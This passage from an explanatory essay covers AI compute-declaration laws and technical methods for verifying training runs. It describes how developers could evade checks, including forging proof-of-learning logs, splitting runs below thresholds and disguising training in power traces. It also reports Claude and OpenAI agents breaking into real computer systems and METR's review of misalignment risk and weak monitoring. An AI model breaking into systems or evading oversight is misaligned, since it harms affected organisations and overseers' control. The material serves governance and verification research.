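| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its safety framework and serious incidents | The public and a new state office | Mostly what the developer sends |
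| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations, safety tests, large computing clusters | The Commerce Department | Mostly what the developer sent |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | No public list of declarations | The federal government | Leading models before release |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Details of chips and customers, in a licence application | The Commerce Department | Export records, and sites where it can arrange a visit |

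The European rule is the only one in force designed to collect the figure itself. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so a notification can be due before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

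The AI Office can demand documents and test the model, if necessary by examining its source code. The model shows its number of parameters (N) but not how much data it was trained on (D), so for D the Office relies on the developer's documents. The Act's article on evaluating these models doesn't mention entering a data centre. If a developer declares nothing, the Office has no figure to question, although it can open an inquiry if a model seems too capable for its declared size.

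California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU level. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer might truthfully arrive at different totals under EU and California law. Developers work out privately whether the law applies and don't have to report the total, so an undercount could go unnoticed.

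Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of how they assessed the risks of using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold.

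Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

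The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty closer to the European one. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI directed companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. Officials could have used the cluster reports to get some idea of which training runs had not been reported. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

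Its nearest successor is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, because in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether developers declare any compute figures under it.

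That framework is separate from the accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed at the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

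The chip rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires companies to get a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, even if the chips never enter China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Applicants must tell the Commerce Department who will use the chips, but this doesn't show what those customers will train. The rule also gives data-centre owners a legal reason to find out who their customers are, and their customer records could later serve as a second source on a developer's compute. If a Chinese firm rented through a shell company, the owner would not learn who the real customer was, and the records would not link the compute to that firm.

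### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also make broader statements about whether their models are safe. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, notes that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

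METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that rating using Anthropic's internal version of the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' inability to do enough damage yet, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

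The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version could have given readers too high an opinion of the monitoring even if every statement in it was true.

METR's reviewers worked only from the report, so they could find weak arguments in it but were unlikely to discover facts that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter any conclusion.

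Anthropic later gave METR much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. By that figure, the public wording was true by a margin of 1.5 percent, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

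The public can't check that judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason, since faster research everywhere is part of the danger, but it leaves readers trusting METR's account of what Anthropic told it. METR did list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

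Some omissions are accidental. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that the company had not noticed earlier. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had also announced three incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

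### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the delay as one of several steps towards rules he would like to see in law. He writes that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

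An outsider can confirm very little of this. New models reach the public months after pretraining starts, so the lack of a new model in December is consistent with either a delayed run or one that began on time. A cloud company that rents chips to Anthropic could see whether they were busy. But Anthropic was still doing smaller-scale research and serving customers with its existing models, so busy chips wouldn't disprove the statement. To disprove it, the cloud company would need to recognise a single large training run, which Anthropic could in principle have split across several suppliers.

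The claim that pretraining had been due in November is even harder to verify, because it concerns a plan. If a company's new chips arrived late and its run couldn't start before January anyway, it could still describe the delay as caution in the same words. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Internal schedules from the summer would settle the question, and emails between managers might too, but the public has neither.

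METR's staff inside Anthropic could inspect such records if they were given access. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and replies that METR has too few people, too many social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gujarat's old pollution audits faced a similar objection. The objection is strongest for judgements, such as whether a risk is low, and matters less for dates, because one evaluator with access to the job logs could check when a large run started.

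Confirming the delay would also not show how much it achieved. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Most of the difference presumably comes from what else continues during the delay, which a statement about one training run doesn't cover.

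After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, chief executive Sam Altman similarly said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic had argued that a joint slowdown would need a credible way to show that companies had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. If rivals are to slow down in return, they need to know that the first company has done so.

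### Liability, records and witnesses

Supporters of declarations can reply that a false declaration is much harder for a company to hide than for a student who used a chatbot. The student may be the only person who knows about the chatbot, whereas dozens of people know when a large training run starts, and their work leaves schedules, bills and messages. If 50 people know that a declaration is false and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

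Whistleblower laws are meant to raise that 1 percent. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who schedules training jobs may fall outside that group, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and former staff, but it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

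A written declaration also records what the company claimed at the time. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish but requires them to keep the full version for five years, so a court could later compare the two. American securities law also lets shareholders sue over materially false statements. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. For a company of that size, such a lawsuit could cost far more than California's penalty.

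Some penalties are too small to deter false declarations. Suppose admitting that a model is over a threshold would cost a developer $20 million in extra testing and delay. A single $1 million penalty would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, so admitting it would cost less than the expected fine if the chance of being caught were above about 7 percent. This assumes the European Commission would impose the maximum fine, and it has barely begun to use these powers.

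The 39 percent figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that 50 colleagues decide independently. They work for the same company, often own its shares and may all believe that speaking up would end their careers. Managers can also ensure that few people know enough to spot a false declaration. An engineer who runs one job may not know what the company declared or which other runs belonged in the total. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of staff, shows that having many witnesses doesn't guarantee disclosure, although a Californian company has far less power over its employees than the Soviet state had.

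Critics also object that an unchecked declaration may be worse than none if officials treat it as settled. A figure of 9 × 10²⁴ looks like a measurement even though it may leave out a failed run, a teacher model or half of the reinforcement learning, and the developer may sincerely believe that the omission was right. Whistleblowers are unlikely to report a calculation that nobody thinks is wrong, and a good-faith exception would protect the company if they did. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a related concession that Amodei made in September about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

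That objection is mostly an argument for better declarations. A form could list pre-training, abandoned runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and teacher models on separate lines, so that a company could leave one out only by entering a false zero. It could also require a signature from the engineers responsible for each line, as Judge Wang in Colorado does from everyone who helps draft a filing. Engineers would then know exactly what the company had declared about their work, and if one refused to sign, the regulator would know where to start asking questions.

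## How a training-run declaration could be checked

A developer that declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations is claiming that the run went as described and that nothing else belongs in the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the checker's work the same way. The checker can recompute parts of the declared run to see whether the description is correct. To tell whether the declaration is complete, the checker needs to know about all of the developer's other chips and what they were doing.

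### Snapshots from the chips

Because the finished model doesn't reveal the amount of training data, a checker needs evidence from the run itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed collecting that evidence on the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model.) During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's parameters, and these numbers change at every step, so a copy of them identifies one moment in one run. The scheme has four steps:

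1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the work and copies the parameters to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash of them and keeps it where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are periodic copies of the whole model. The checker receives only hashes of the transcript.
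3. An inspector draws chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those parameters. The two sides load it into a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection, and re-run parts of the training.

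The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand. The hash prevents the developer from swapping them later. If a sampled chip worked on an undeclared run, the developer must either hand over that run's transcript or forge another.

Inspectors need to check only some of the chips. If 1 percent of registered chips did undeclared work, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, about 5 percent of chips go 30 days without one, which lowers the chance of detection only to about 94 percent.

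The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips used in the run. A run on 32,000 chips uses 32 percent of a fleet of 100,000, so eight inspections would probably catch it. If the same 32,000 chips could be anywhere among 10 million, inspectors would need to check about 940. Shavit estimated that finding any run of 10²⁵ operations in a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

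The checker still has to trust the firmware, and therefore the chip maker that signs it. The checker also has to trust the register, because a chip missing from it will never be selected, however large the sample. Shavit offered a design, not a working system, and found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would need an exemption until someone finds a way to do this, and the guarantee would not cover them.

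### Re-running parts of the run

Step 4 draws on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for developers to prove they own a model by showing that they trained it. The developer logs the checkpoints, data and settings. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the checker trains from the earlier checkpoint on the data that the developer says came next, then measures how close the result is to the later checkpoint. The match can't be exact, because hardware noise makes even runs with the same data and settings give different results.

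Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and the developer faked 5 percent of them. A random sample of 59 segments would include at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, and re-running the sample would take about 6 percent of the original computation. For a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, this would still occupy 1,000 chips for about 15 days, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

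This calculation assumes that every fake segment fails the test. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that these records can be forged, and concluded that the method can't be made provably secure without a better theory of how training works. A developer hiding a run is also better placed to forge a record than someone who stole a model. The developer has the true history to work from, and Shavit warns that the developer might spend more computation on the forgery than on the original run.

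A developer could report one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations as two runs of 6 × 10²⁴, both below the EU's threshold, by claiming that the parameters halfway through were the start of a new model. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that a checker can reproduce them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to adjust the record later. The checker also tests whether a checkpoint scores unusually well on the data that the developer says came immediately before it, because a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen. If the checkpoint doesn't, the declared data are probably not the real data. These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning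 then known, but new attacks could still evade them. A transcript that passes the tests gives the amount of data as well as its content, which addresses the weakest part of a compute declaration.

### Chips that sign reports

A checker would not need to re-run any of the training if the chips could produce signed records of what they ran. In remote attestation, a chip starts up only with approved software, computes a hash of the program it runs, and signs a report with a private key stored inside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe "workload certificates" that would use such signatures to link a model to the code and data that produced it. The developer would reveal only hashes, and the checker would only have to verify the signature.

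The checker then has to trust that the chip maker installed the key honestly and that the key has stayed secret, since anyone with a copy can sign as that chip. The checker also needs to know that a report is fresh, because a developer could replay an old one or set a clock wrongly. The usual remedy is to send the chip a new random number to include in its answer. People with physical access to secure chips have repeatedly broken their protections, and a developer has that access to its own chips.

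A certificate for one training run also doesn't rule out other runs. Baker and colleagues outline firmware that would certify everything a chip did, so that a developer couldn't leave a run uncertified. This would require security features that nobody can disable without being detected.

Developers and governments have tried parts of this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. The demonstration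 showed that outsiders can test private material, but it did not show that they can reconstruct how a developer trained a model.

A prototype called *AIBoMGen* (2026) comes closer to a training record. An engineer submits a job, and the system trains the model, hashes the data and results, and signs the record as it goes. So far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which is far simpler than training a large language model.

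### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. The developer publishes hash-like commitments to the data and the model, along with a proof that training on the data produces the model. Checking the proof is usually much faster than redoing the calculation, and the checker doesn't need to trust the chip maker.

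The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a system that took 72 seconds to produce a 350-megabyte proof for one training pass of logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, over about 262,000 examples. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove one update, using 64 examples, of a network with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one update of a model with 100 billion parameters would take up to 10,000 seconds to prove, and 100,000 updates would take up to about 30 years. Real training also uses far more data per update.

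Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. They cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes per update on a small image network. Their own method instead proves how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in under half a second. This could expose a false claim about a model's abilities, but the score doesn't show how much computation went into training.

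Zero-knowledge proofs may become practical for fine-tuning sooner than for full training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers every step of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. For full training, having an auditor repeat the run takes much less compute than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to see the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports that its version of this method is about 220 times more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof for a small image network.

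| Method | What the developer reveals | What the checker recomputes | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots from chips | Hashes, and full transcripts inside a trusted cluster | Random parts of the run | Firmware, chip register, cluster |
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data, settings | Random parts of the run | That nobody has forged the log |
| Proof of training data | The same, with a seed fixed in advance | Parts of the run, and scores on the declared data | That the tests catch new forgeries |
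| Remote attestation | Signed hashes of software and data | Only the signature | Chip maker, secret key, freshness of the report |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments and a proof | Only the proof | The cryptography |

### Hidden work on known chips

Even a perfect proof of one training run doesn't show what the developer's other chips were doing. Chips that serve customers may also train a hidden model at other times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. A more promising test is whether a chip's power use matches the work its owner declared.

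Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested checking a declaration by recording a chip during permitted work and watching for later departures from that record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built and tested such a check. A sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained software to recognize the current when the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating text, and to flag anything else.

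It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a firm rate, but if the rate held, a fleet of 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore brief alarms and look for patterns across many chips over days, which should be possible because a large training run lasts for weeks. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise until it gets past the sensor.

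The recording of permitted work is another weak point, because the developer's chips produce it. Adding 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm level made the check miss all of one kind of hidden training. The check raised no extra alarms and still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it worked. Someone therefore has to watch what the chip is doing during the recording.

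An alternative is to teach the software to recognise training itself. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97 percent accuracy this way, and that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98 percent across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43 percent against one disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's software had not learned.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a building's power meter can detect training hidden among declared customer work. After a day, the best disguise still went undetected in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. A developer who used it for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have to hide almost twice as many chip-hours, which would make the gap in the accounts easier to see.

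Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only slow ones to the outside. Answering questions in text needs little traffic, whereas chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. One full exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. That takes more than two days over a link of one megabyte per second, and would still take half an hour if the developer compressed the updates a hundredfold. The limits need only modest changes to existing equipment, plus cameras and inspections to check that nobody has added a cable. They would also hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and new training methods might need less traffic.

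*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes letting traffic through but recording a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves the cluster. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes chips outside the monitored cluster.

### Chips that nobody declared

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, according to Shavit. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the plant and require an update whenever somebody sells or scraps it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a register of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. Registering the millions of chips that companies had already bought would be harder because, as far as Scher and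 Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

A register entry for a chip's location can be false, but servers in known places might be able to check it by sending the chip a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not which building. It fails if somebody copies the chip's key to another computer and sends the replies from there. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method is two to four years away.

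Cloud providers' records cover chips that a developer rents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers calculate each customer's total computation and report it to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. A customer could split a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers, and each would report only 2 × 10²⁵. The proposal therefore suggests a platform where providers could share information.

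Governments could look for secret data centres using satellite and thermal images, electricity records and visits to suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this less reliable than tracking chips, because AI data centres look much like other data centres and several small sites can train a model together. These methods may work if the only concern is sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

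The people who work on a model are another source of evidence. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors could interview these people as well as wait for whistleblowers, and spies could approach them without the developer's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a secret training run would need fewer people if AI did more of the work.

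### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Each is supposed to be able to check a whole declaration, so that the others serve as backup:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic to compare with declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
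| Physical sensors | Power use to compare with declared work, alongside re-runs | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence without the developer's consent | Third parties can't easily check it |

If three layers of checks each missed 30 percent of violations, and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7 percent of violations would get past all three. Failures may well be related, because a state that can corrupt a chip's design may also be able to bribe an inspector. But the layers can also help each other, since corrupting a chip takes people who might talk. A cheat will also choose the weakest part of the system, so excellent sensors in every known data centre achieve little if nobody looks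 for unknown data centres.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. It estimated that devices outside the chips might need as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. The shorter estimate looks optimistic given RAND's list of unsolved problems, and Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult and expensive it would be to install such devices widely.

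These estimates count from when governments commit, so time alone doesn't bring the systems closer. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of hardware in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. By comparison, replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The 2026 tests are progress, but they involve single chips, small models or one building's power supply. The trusted cluster that could re-run parts of a leading developer's training is still a proposal.

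All three reports plan for a government prepared to spend billions on cheating. An official checking a company's declaration has an easier task, because the company must obey local courts and usually buys its chips and electricity from others. To check a declared figure such as 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the official could start with chip purchases, cloud bills and job logs, then re-run a few segments of the training if those records disagreed. None of this requires a new kind of chip, but the re-run requires a secure place.

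### Secrecy, cost and surveillance

Developers' main objection is that a re-run exposes the model, the data and the code, which are their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this material as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The proposed solution is a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, that would take in the developer's files and release little more than a yes or no. Harack adds that a human inspector remembers what they see, whereas both sides can read a program beforehand and confirm that it keeps nothing. This is a good argument about the program, but the hardware it runs on must also be secure, and Harack and colleagues list the design of such a centre as research still to be done. Power meters and chip registers avoid most of the problem because they reveal far less.

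The cost of checking depends on how much certainty the checker wants. Pausing chips for snapshots slows training, 1,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each fill a petabyte of storage, and re-runs use chips that could be earning money. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra 1 percent on their computing bill much more readily than 20 percent. Sensors outside the chips avoid the $120 billion cost of replacing chips, but putting one on every chip still means making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

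Others worry about how governments would use the system. Baker and colleagues warn that it could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. Some designs would make chips stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed, so whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and checking only clusters of thousands of chips, which would exempt home computers and small laboratories.

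That limit may be hard to keep. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they do, and training methods keep improving, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller sites or accept that they will miss some runs. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors will miss some. They doubt that checks can hold back any particular ability indefinitely, and would use them to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.
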